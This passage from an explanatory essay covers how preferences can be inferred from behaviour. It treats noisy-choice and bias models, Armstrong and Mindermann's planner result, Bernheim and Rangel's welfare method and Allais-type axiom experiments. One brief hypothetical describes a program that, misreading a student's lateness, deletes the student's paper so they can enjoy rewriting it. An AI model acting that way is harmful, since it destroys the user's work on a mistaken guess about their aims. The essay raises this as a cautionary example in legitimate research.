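Limited attention fits all 167 people in the poncho experiment, but it also fits every random chooser, so this fit is no evidence that people choose this way. Before the narrowing, one participant's choices had nearly 351,000 limited-attention explanations. Two people in the dress experiment were left with only one.

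An adviser could instead assume a single ranking and treat the choices that don't fit it as mistakes. For most of the 82 and 167 people, this meant setting aside one or two choices, and left an average of about 1.5 possible rankings each. The fit was closer than random choice would plausibly produce in 68% of cases in the dress experiment and 80% in the poncho experiment. So the models that fit perfectly often leave many rankings possible, while a model that fits less well usually leaves only one.

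A definite answer can still be wrong. For the woman choosing lunch, the ranking that requires the fewest mistakes is x, then y, then z, which requires only one mistake. That ranking is right if she seldom makes mistakes, but if she overlooks most of the menu, her true ranking may be the reverse.

### Restricting the planners

Economists who use the method of revealed preference consider only one planner, which always takes the best available action. The obvious reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is therefore that nobody needs to consider every planner. They accept the single planner as a reasonable approximation in many settings, but point out that people can fail to reach a goal within their power without wanting to fail.

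A slightly looser restriction allows for random slips. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes work from 2018 in which Laurent Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent usually takes the best action and otherwise acts at random. They also favoured simple utility functions. The restriction rules out the planner that always does the worst thing, and it lets an observer draw real conclusions from behaviour. But the observer will still mistake a person's most regular errors for preferences, as with the noisy-choice models that Christiano criticised.

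Probability theory shows where the assumption enters. To find out how likely the woman's policy is if her aims are R, an observer has to average over the planners she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The observer cannot compute the sum without P(p), the probability of each planner. The observer cannot infer P(p) from her choices, because it is needed to learn anything about her aims from those choices.

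The planner also determines whether an advertisement has informed someone or manipulated them. Suppose a man buys an expensive watch only after a manipulative advertising campaign. If his planner is rational throughout, he wants the watch once he has seen the campaign. If it is rational except under manipulation, his wants never changed and the campaign overrode them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their notation can express both accounts and that both fit everything he does. To prefer the second, an observer must assume that choices made under manipulation are poor evidence of what someone wants.

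### Looking at how the choice was made

Facts about the brain might distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include another king and two tens. Only a player with the other two tens can beat her. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

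Perhaps she wants to win money, has worked out the odds from the cards, and expects to win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and infers from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two sets of rewards are exact negatives of each other, and both lead her to call.

If Alice were a computer program, the difference between the two versions of her would seem obvious from the code. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

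It looks obvious because the programmer has labelled one of the quantities "P_win". A brain has no such labels, so an observer would have to establish that a quantity in it represents Alice's chance of winning. A signal that rises and falls with the odds in hundreds of different games would be good evidence. Neuroscientists would still have to assume that Alice wants whatever her calculation is set up to bring about. That is plausible for a deliberate decision at a card table, but less so for a smoker, whose brain is set up to bring about the next cigarette whether or not the smoker wants it.

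Alice's friends could watch what she does when she can see Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, because people already make many assumptions about each other's behaviour. People also tend to agree about who wants what and who is being foolish. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and they hope researchers can find a small set of these assumptions and learn the rest from data.

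### Kosoy's proposal

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that behaviour is enough to ascribe a utility function. She accepts that any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, but proposes looking for the aims that the behaviour serves unusually well for its complexity.

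Her approach gives a score to each combination of a utility function and a prior. First find the simplest policy that would do at least as well as the person's own, by the standard of that utility function and prior. Then

score = complexity of that policy − complexity of the utility function − complexity of the prior

A high score means that the aims are easy to state but hard to achieve as well as this person does. For example, a strong chess player's aim of winning takes a few lines to write down. If the measure of complexity counts computing time as well as program length, any policy that wins as often is complex, so the score is high.

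The degenerate explanations do badly. A utility function that rewards exactly what the player does is about as complex as the player's policy, so subtracting one complexity from the other leaves roughly nothing. If the player is indifferent to everything, the simplest possible policy does just as well as the player's. If the player is trying to lose, resigning on the first move does better and requires almost no program. This improves on a plain preference for simplicity, which could not exclude any of these explanations.

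The method also assumes that people's aims are the ones they pursue most skilfully. Consider a man who wants to stop drinking. His few attempts are feeble and fail, but he is ingenious at hiding bottles, inventing errands and concealing his drinking at work. A very simple policy would do as well as he does at staying sober, while only a complex one would do as well at drinking in secret. Drinking therefore scores higher as his aim. Yet he might say that drinking is what he most needs help to stop, and many people would believe him.

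Kosoy gives another reason for optimism, arguing that irrational behaviour is best seen as the result of limited resources, small errors or noise, because people act differently once they learn that they have behaved irrationally. If that is generally true, a person's aims may be easier to separate from their mistakes than the examples of the chess player and the drinker suggest. But this relies on another normative assumption, that the choice someone makes after learning about a bias is closer to their aims than the choice they made before.

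The mathematics is also unfinished. In the comments under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader questioned a conjecture about utility functions that share an optimal policy, and the reply conceded that it was "obviously false" as stated. One can alter a utility function only in what follows some action the optimal policy never takes, so that everything after that action is worth zero. The same policy can remain optimal, yet the two functions imply different advice for someone who has taken that action by accident, because the original ranks some ways of continuing above others while the altered one ranks them all equally. The reply also suggested possible repairs.

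### Hume's "is" and "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of a problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that we cannot derive what ought to be from premises only about what is. In the theorem, the person's behaviour is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and an assumption about the planner has to connect them.

The comparison is right about the form of the argument. In both cases, the conclusion requires a premise that was not among the observations, and collecting more observations of the same kind will not provide it.

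The theorem goes further than Hume's point in one respect. Hume was concerned with what can be deduced, but many reasonable conclusions cannot be deduced from the evidence. Physicists cannot deduce the existence of electrons from their instrument readings, but they can argue that electrons are the best explanation for them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that one standard way of choosing the best explanation, preferring the simplest, is not enough to infer aims from behaviour.

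In another respect, the theorem about planners covers less ground than Hume's argument, because it doesn't address whether people ought to do what serves their wants. What the woman with the coin bet wants is arguably a fact about her, like her height or her memory of last Tuesday. If her friend discovered that she cares about a lost dollar exactly as much as a gained one, he would have learned another such fact. He would also need the premise that she ought to do what serves her wants before he could conclude that she ought to take the bet. Most advisers accept that premise without discussion, but Hume's argument applies to it.

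The two problems merge if there is no well-defined answer to what she wants, which Christiano thought likely. Her friend would then have to decide which of her reactions to count as her aims, no matter how much he knew about her.

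## Deciding which choices are mistakes

To help the woman with the coin bet, an adviser needs more than a record of her choices. One option is to assume a model of how she makes errors and use it to infer what she wants from what she does. Another is to treat none of her choices as mistakes and see how complete a ranking they support together.

### Inferring aims from noisy choices

The commonest error model assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip. If U(*a*) is the utility of option *a*, the probability that someone picks it is

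P(*a*) ∝ exp(β U(*a*))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, you divide each option's exponential by the total for all the options. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she nearly always picks the best option.

Suppose the woman's friend thinks there is an even chance that a lost dollar really matters 2.25 times as much to her as a dollar won. Otherwise, he thinks, the two matter equally. The bet is then worth either −37.5 or 25 to her, and refusing is worth 0. With β at 0.04, the formula gives

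P(refuse | losses matter more) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.04 × −37.5)) ≈ 0.82

P(refuse | losses matter equally) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.04 × 25)) ≈ 0.27

She refuses. The probability that losses matter more to her rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.75

If she refuses the same bet three times, it rises to 0.97.

Her friend becomes confident so quickly because the formula treats her mistakes as independent, and three independent mistakes in a row are unlikely. But perhaps she gives losses a weight of 2.25 whenever she chooses, whether or not they will matter to her later. Then she refuses with probability 0.82 either way, and he learns nothing from her refusals about what she wants.

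He might give these two error models equal probability. After one refusal, the probability that losses matter more to her rises to 0.60, but no number of refusals can raise it above two-thirds. The remaining third is the chance that she makes the same mistake every time.

### A walk past the donut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built error models for two kinds of mistake that people repeat. One is acting on a false belief. The other is hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue whatever is close at hand. An outcome with utility U that is a time *d* away has a present value of

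U / (1 + *kd*)

where *k* is the strength of the tendency. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

In their main example, Alice sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café. The route passes a donut shop, where she stops and eats. Another branch of the same chain is slightly closer to where she started.

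Suppose the donut shop on Alice's route is three minutes away, the café is five minutes away, and *k* is 1 per minute. When she sets off, a donut is worth a quarter of its utility and the café a sixth, so she heads for the café only if its utility is more than 1.5 times that of a donut. At the shop door, a donut is worth its full utility and the café, still two minutes away, is worth a third of its utility, so she gives in only if the café's utility is less than three times that of a donut. She did both, so if a donut has a utility of 6, the café's must be between 9 and 18. On this reading, Alice prefers the café even though she ate a donut.

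Alice did not foresee the temptation. Evans and colleagues also describe Beth, who has similar tastes but knows she would give in. She takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. If her route takes six minutes, the café must score more than 10.5, or the detour would not be worth it. It must also score less than 18, or she could have taken the shorter route without giving in.

Other error models lead to different conclusions about Alice, and to different advice:

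| Explanation of Alice's route | What she prefers | What a friend should do |
|---|---|---|
| She did not foresee the temptation | The café | Suggest another route |
| She did not know the nearer branch was open | Donuts | Tell her about the nearer branch |
| She likes the donuts at the farther branch more | Those donuts | Leave her alone |
| She slipped at random | Unclear | Wait for more evidence |

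Evans and colleagues wrote a program that initially assigns equal probability to many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise, then updates those probabilities based on the route. They compared its conclusions with those of human volunteers in three experiments.

In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew all about the restaurants and had gone to the café on two earlier trips. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

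In another, volunteers had no such background and explained the routes in their own words. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program's three most probable explanations were also the volunteers' top three, but this was an easy test because the only remaining category was "other".

In the last experiment, 50 people saw three trips by the same walker, who ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. The full program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 27 of the 50 volunteers (54%) also thought so. The volunteers were almost evenly divided, but the result does suggest that many people do more than count choices.

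These experiments compare the program's answers with volunteers' opinions, because an invented walker has no real preferences to check against. If the volunteers share a mistaken idea of how temptation works, a program that matches their opinions will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

### Choices made with better information

Economists can sometimes avoid modelling a mistake in detail by finding a situation in which people are unlikely to make it. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) describes an experiment on sales taxes by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, in which shoppers saw the tax only at the register in one setting and as part of the posted price in the other. Demand fell significantly when the posted price included the tax, although the total cost was the same.

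The researchers assumed that shoppers maximise their utility when the posted price includes the tax. They used shoppers' choices in that setting as the standard for judging those made when the posted price excluded the tax.

Suppose a shopper buys shampoo with a posted price of $10 and pays another 80 cents in tax at the register. When the label says $10.80, she leaves the shampoo on the shelf. If it is worth $10.50 to her, she lost 30 cents by buying it, and the clearer label prevented a mistake. But she might think the shampoo is worth $11 and leave it because the label reminds her how much she resents the tax. In that case, the clearer label cost her 20 cents.

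The fall in demand fits both accounts. It is reasonable to assume that most shoppers choose better when they can see the full price. The conclusion that the hidden tax misled them depends on this assumption, which the experiment does not test.

### When the error model is wrong

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses an example to show how a wrong model of a person's errors can mislead an adviser. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated how long the paper would take. A program that attributed the late nights to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

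Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the error model from data instead. They simulated agents moving around small grids in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or misjudged the chance that a move would go wrong. Each kind also had a noisy version that sometimes made random mistakes.

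The program inferred the rewards from the agents' moves. The researchers then planned the best route for those inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected:

| Agent | Assumed to be perfect | Assumed to be noisy | Error model learned from known rewards | Error model learned, starting from perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% |
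| Noisy version of it | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Unforeseen temptation | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% |
| Noisy version of it | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Average of all 12 agents | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

Learning the error model did better on average than assuming one, but both learning methods needed extra information or assumptions. One was given the agent's rewards in 7,000 examples. The other started by assuming that the agent was close to perfect, and adjusted from there.

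When the researchers removed that starting assumption, the average fell to 2.6%. Yet this version of the program predicted the agents' behavior best. In new grids, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that kept the assumption. This experiment supports Christiano's claim that predicting people better doesn't necessarily tell us more about what they want.

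Learning also introduces errors, because the neural network could only approximate an agent's planning. When the researchers used an exact model of perfect planning, they recovered 98% of the perfect planner's reward, but only 9% for a noisy version of that planner. They recommend combining known human biases with learning from data. They tested only simulated agents, each with the same bias in every task, while real people probably have different biases at work and at the supermarket.

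An error model will never be exactly right, so it matters how much a small inaccuracy in it can distort the inferred rewards. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that in the worst case the distortion can be arbitrarily large. They also identify conditions under which the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model lowers the limit on how wrong the rewards can be.

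Under the noisy-choice formula, a small error in how often someone chooses an option can cause a large error in her inferred utilities. With β at 1, someone who picks tea over coffee 99% of the time has a utility gap of about 4.6 between the two. At 99.99%, the gap is about 9.2. An error of about one percentage point in her rate of choosing tea therefore doubles the inferred strength of her preference. If she picked tea about half the time, the same error would hardly change it.

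Mistakes about which options a person could consider are especially dangerous. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive package because its flashy design keeps her from judging the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that thinks she compared them fairly will conclude that she values flashy packaging. In the paper's most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. Other errors do less harm, so a designer who is unsure may be able to err in a safer direction.

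A bias can even help an observer who knows about it infer what someone wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational walker avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from the walker's path which one is. An overoptimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is.

### Limited attention and signals from the brain

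Two accounts of the same purchases can also imply different amounts of harm from a price rise. In an example from Patel, two-thirds of people buy a product at $1, one-third buy it at $2, and nobody buys it at $3.

Perhaps everyone notices the product but people value it differently, at anything from nothing to $3. Or perhaps everyone values it at $3, but each person stops considering it once the price passes a personal limit. If the price rises from $1 to $2, the two accounts imply these losses:

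| Group (a third of people each) | Loss if tastes differ | Loss if attention differs |
|---|---|---|
| Never bought it | $0 | $0 |
| Stop buying it | Between $0 and $1 | At least $2 |
| Keep buying it | $1 | $1 |

People who stop buying because of their tastes never valued the product at more than $2, so they lose less than a dollar. People who stop considering the product lose something that was worth at least $3 to them and cost $1. The average loss is 50 cents if tastes explain why people stopped buying, and at least a dollar if they stopped considering the product.

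Patel proves that whenever a standard model of differing tastes fits the sales at every price, some model of differing attention fits them too. There is evidence that people do have price limits, since a high price affected which smartphones half the students in a survey Patel cites considered. But Patel's model also assumes that everyone values the product equally, and its measure of one buyer's loss depends partly on what other buyers do. Patel calls this philosophically unappealing and recommends checking the results by experiment where possible.

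Brain measurements might help distinguish between accounts like these. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, compares two explanations of why teenagers start smoking. One, the theory of rational addiction, is that they are carrying out a consistent plan. The other is that cues such as the sight of a cigarette override their long-term aims. Both can fit the same smoking, the same response to expected price changes, and even the same stated wish to stop.

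Dopamine neurons fire more than usual when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. The two explanations imply different patterns of such surprises for the same purchases, so measuring dopamine activity could in principle distinguish them. Zhu concludes that existing studies can't yet do so, because most of them used animals or people looking at smoking cues in a scanner.

Even perfect measurements would still leave open which utility function to judge a person's choices by. Suppose a smoker has a long-run utility function that favours health and a short-run one that favours the next cigarette, and researchers know exactly how the brain combines them. A policy that removes smoking cues might score well on the long-run function and badly on the short-run one. The smoker's choices and brain signals are the same whichever function an observer uses as the standard, so Zhu argues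 that they cannot determine which one to use.

Zhu applies this to the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco sales by date of birth. The government argued for the Act using a health standard, not brain measurements. It valued each year of life in good health at £70,000 and described most smokers as people who "have had their choices taken away by addiction". Better neuroscience could test that description, but it could not show that health was the right standard.

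### A ranking that overrules no choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a method that needs no error model. It ranks *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

"Never" covers every situation in which the person might choose. A situation consists of a menu and the conditions surrounding the choice, such as the time, the wording or the default option. Deciding what belongs to an option and what belongs to the conditions takes judgement. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red if an official picks it for you, so its colour belongs to the option, while the time at which you would have picked it belongs to the conditions. If every detail belonged to the option, no option would appear on two menus, and we could learn nothing about one menu from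 choices made from another.

The woman whose lunch choices went in a circle never chose *y* when *x* was available, or *z* when *y* was available, so *x* ranks above *y* and *y* ranks above *z*. But she chose *z* when only *x* and *z* were on the menu, and *x* when all three were, so neither *x* nor *z* ranks above the other.

This ranking is not transitive, but it is acyclic, meaning that it never goes in a circle. If some options did form a circle, each ranking above the next, then whatever she picked from a menu of those options, another option on the menu would rank above it. This is a contradiction, because she never picks an option when one that ranks above it is available.

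The argument requires the woman to choose something from every finite menu, and all of those choices have to count. Without her choice from the three-lunch menu, the ranking would go in a circle, and an adviser could recommend one "improvement" after another until she was back where she started.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can make finer distinctions without overruling a choice. If another ranking places *x* above *y*, and she sometimes chooses *y* when *x* is available, that ranking implies that she could have done better. A ranking that never overrules her can therefore place *x* above *y* only if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, and in that case Bernheim and Rangel's ranking also places *x* above *y*.

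The method is useful when somebody else has to choose for her. For example, a colleague ordering her lunch can use it to see that *x* would suit her better than *y*. The method is less useful to someone who wants to know which of her own choices to change, because it never identifies a mistake among the choices it counts.

Refusing to overrule any of her choices can also get her preferences backwards. In one of Akgün and Gerasimou's models, she really ranks *z* first, then *y*, then *x*, but overlooks the better option on most menus. If that explanation is right, her choices put *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* only because she keeps making the same mistakes. Patel reports that Masatlioglu and colleagues found the same problem in their own model of limited attention. So even refusing to overrule any choice requires assuming that a choice someone makes every time is a good guide to what is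 better for them.

### How much stays unranked

A single exception is enough to leave two options unranked. Suppose a patient picks one cancer treatment when her doctor describes the results as deaths and the other when the doctor describes them as survivals. The treatments are then unranked, even if she picks the same one under a hundred other descriptions.

Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Their method allows us to conclude either that buying nothing is best for him, since he chose that from the full range, or that strawberry is best, since he chose it whenever the decision was simple.

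For people who favour the present, very little may be left. Suppose that each day a woman gives everything after that day a weight of 0.95, and otherwise treats all later days alike. If *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on are the utilities of what she gets each day, she values a plan on the first day at

U = *u*₁ + 0.95(*u*₂ + *u*₃ + *u*₄ + …)

Bernheim and Rangel show that plan C ranks above plan D only if W(C) is greater than U(D), where

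W = *u*₁ + 0.95*u*₂ + 0.95²*u*₃ + 0.95³*u*₄ + …

If two plans each bring a single benefit in 30 days, one ranks higher only if its benefit is at least about 4.4 times as large as the other's. If the benefits come in a year, it has to be about 130 million times as large. She would always take the larger benefit if offered only those two plans, but the ranking also counts her choices from longer menus, where a series of daily temptations could lead her to the smaller one. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with short periods like these, their method may help with brief procrastination but not with planning for retirement.

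The method gives clearer answers when people choose more consistently. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as someone's choices get closer to maximising a single utility function, the method's ranking approaches that function's ranking. An adviser can therefore ignore small inconsistencies without going far wrong. The method gives the least guidance for people whose choices conflict most, and they may be the ones who most want advice.

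### Discarding some of the choices

Discarding some situations makes the ranking more informative. Fewer situations mean fewer exceptions, so options that were unranked may become ranked. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, but want advisers to say which situations they discarded and why.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating situations in which a person misunderstands the options as suspect, and discarding the choices made in them. They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in other situations. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, see no cars, and step in front of traffic coming from the right, but nobody would conclude that they wanted to be hit. An adviser could identify suspect situations by testing what the person knew, or by asking whether the person had overlooked something. Bernheim and Rangel also use evidence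 from neuroscience to argue that drug cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, and they would discard the choices addicts make near those cues.

The case of the tourists is easy because they misunderstood a plain fact about the road. Other cases are more controversial. Suppose a man chooses fruit for tomorrow's lunch, but chooses cake when tomorrow comes. Some people would discard the choice of cake because he made it under temptation. Others would discard the choice of fruit because he made it too far in advance to appreciate the cake. Bernheim and Rangel say that his choices alone cannot settle which one to discard.

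They also consider keeping only choices that form a consistent pattern. For the woman who favours the present, this could mean counting the plans she would commit to all at once and discarding those she reaches one day at a time. With an ordinary budget, the best plan is then the one she would commit to on the first day. This gives a definite answer, but it assumes that a single commitment is a better guide than a series of daily decisions. The adviser also still has to decide how large a pattern must be before it counts, because any choice is consistent on its own.

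All these refinements bring back the judgements about mistakes that the method was meant to avoid. Those judgements can change the ranking, as in the example of the woman and the coin bet. If she refuses the bet in every situation, refusing ranks above accepting. If she would accept it after an hour with a statistician, the two become unranked. If her friend then discards every refusal she made without considering the prize, and that leaves no refusals, accepting ranks above refusing.

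He could ask her which of her choices should count. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer would be another choice, made at a particular time and in particular conditions. If her answers differed from one occasion to another, asking her to choose between them would raise the same problem.

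## Whether people correct their choices when shown the axioms

Some of people's judgments about which of their choices should count are better informed than others. If an adviser shows a woman that two of her choices conflict with a principle she accepts, and she then changes one of them, it seems fair to say she has found her own mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage corrected himself in this way in the 1950s, after his answers to two questions from the economist Maurice Allais at a meeting in Paris conflicted with a principle he accepted.

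### The Allais choices

In the dollar version that Savage used, the first choice is between A and B:

- A: $500,000 for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing

The second choice is between C and D:

- C: an 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $2.5 million, otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk a certain fortune, but when they will probably win nothing either way, they go for the larger prize. Let u(0), u(0.5) and u(2.5) be the utilities of winning nothing, half a million and two and a half million dollars. For someone who maximises expected utility,

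A over B means 0.11 u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.01 u(0)

D over C means 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(0.5)

The first line comes from subtracting 0.89 u(0.5) from both sides of the comparison, and the second from subtracting 0.89 u(0). The two lines contradict each other, so no utility function for money fits both choices.

Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais offered the example as an argument about how a rational person may choose. Allais did not think that people who choose A and D are making a mistake.

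### Savage's tickets

Savage had chosen A and D himself. Thinking it over later, he imagined settling each gamble by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2.5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by the sure-thing principle they should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Both choices are therefore about whether to give up $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. Savage decided not to, so he kept A and changed D to C. He wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that he had "corrected an error", although he granted that in an important sense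 preferences cannot be wrong.

The principle alone did not determine which answer he should change. Someone who would take the ten chances in eleven could accept the same table, keep D and change A to B. If a person chooses A and D and accepts the principle, her adviser can conclude that one answer is a mistake, but has to ask her about the eleven tickets to find out which.

The table may also leave out regret, as Ms Jones's urn did. A person who draws ticket 1 under B has lost half a million dollars she could have had for certain, while under D she was always likely to win nothing. If she thinks this difference should count, she has a reason to choose A and D that Savage's argument does not address. But if every such feeling counts as part of the outcome, no choice would violate the principle.

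### Hearing the other side

In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, MacCrimmon (1968) gave business executives choices designed to provoke violations of the axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, take this early work as a sign that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. They also point out that such studies had small samples and little or no money at stake, and that the experimenter could steer the discussion.

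Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead in "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974). They asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices like Allais's. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for following it, those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's pattern, and everyone chose again. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern.

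*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed this result with real money. In their first experiment, 60 of 147 people violated the principle before reading an argument. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to following it. But 33 of the 87 who had followed the principle abandoned it after reading Allais's argument, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61.

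If Humphrey and Kruse had shown an argument only to the 60 violators, the number would have fallen to 28, and they might have reported that most people correct the mistake once someone explains it.

The arguments changed which violations people made. At first, about as many people made the reverse of Allais's choices as made Allais's own. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators made Allais's choices. Few people kept to the reverse pattern, which none of the arguments supported.

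### Choosing the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, wanted people to be judged by rules they had chosen themselves. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and offered them six rules. Two were transitivity and independence. The others were:

- Dominance: if one gamble gives a better chance of beating every level of prize, choose it.
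- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose one gamble out of three, choose it again when one of the other two is no longer available.
- Branch independence: if two gambles share a part, replacing that part in both of them should not change your choice. Allais's pattern breaks this rule, because C and D are A and B with an 89% chance of $500,000 replaced by an 89% chance of nothing.
- Consistency: if the same two gambles come up again, make the same choice.

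Coloured circles stood for the gambles. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chose blue over orange and orange over green would automatically get blue instead of green. Participants who selected a rule agreed to let the experimenters apply it to gambles they had not yet seen, possibly for real money; otherwise, they would make the choice themselves.

Everyone then made 33 choices between gambles, many of them taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the rules. Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

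| Rule | People who selected it | Violations reviewed | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
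| All six | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The last three columns give shares of violations, so someone who broke a rule four times counts four times.

Selecting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, versus 24% for those who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations can be mistakes, meaning that a person would not maintain them after understanding the axiom and what it implies for the choice. They do not claim that violations are generally mistakes.

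### Were people just obeying?

A participant might change an answer because the experimenter seems to be hinting that it is wrong. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, for instance, someone who chose the blue gamble over the orange one and the orange over the green would get the green gamble instead of the blue. On average, only 11% of participants selected a given opposite. When their choices conflicted with an opposite they had selected, they changed the choices in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. If participants had only been following hints, the figures for the rules and their opposites would have been similar.

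Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a further experiment online with 500 people. Those who had selected independence changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, but those who had selected its opposite changed their choices to fit that just as often. The 31% rate for independence is therefore poor evidence that people hold it as a standard.

The online participants also answered puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Of those who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit the independence axiom and 17% dropped the axiom. Of those who scored above average, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. So the less reflective participants were more likely to move towards the axiom. Some may have used it to avoid a difficult decision. One participant switched every choice that broke the axiom, remarking that those had been the hardest to make.

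Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data because the original test gave extra weight to people with many violations and to rules with many questions. They compared how often people changed their choices to fit each rule with how often they did so to fit its opposite, and found a clear difference only for the rules on irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

They then tested the irrelevant-alternatives rule on 451 people online. On average, people who had selected the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This supports the original finding, but most of the violations remained. 78% of participants selected the rule and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected both. Someone who selects two contradictory rules has probably not understood them, so selecting a rule in an online experiment is weak evidence of a person's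 standards.

### When people can see a reason to break the rule

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the earlier design favoured the axioms. Almost any rule looks sensible beside its opposite, and coloured circles don't show why someone might want an exception. They dropped the opposites, called the rules "choice assistants", and showed 237 people in Bonn what each gamble would pay in each event. Participants could revise all their choices related to a rule at once, whether or not they had selected or broken it.

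One of their pairs of gambles looked like this:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30. The first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the dominance rule requires choosing the first. But someone who chooses the first and lands in the last column gets nothing and knows that the other gamble would have paid €30. To avoid that regret, a person might choose the second gamble and give up 36 cents on average. In an earlier experiment with a similar pair, 42% of 90 people chose the dominated gamble.

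Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept it and ended up rejecting the rule. About 70% of the violations that met either definition were intentional.

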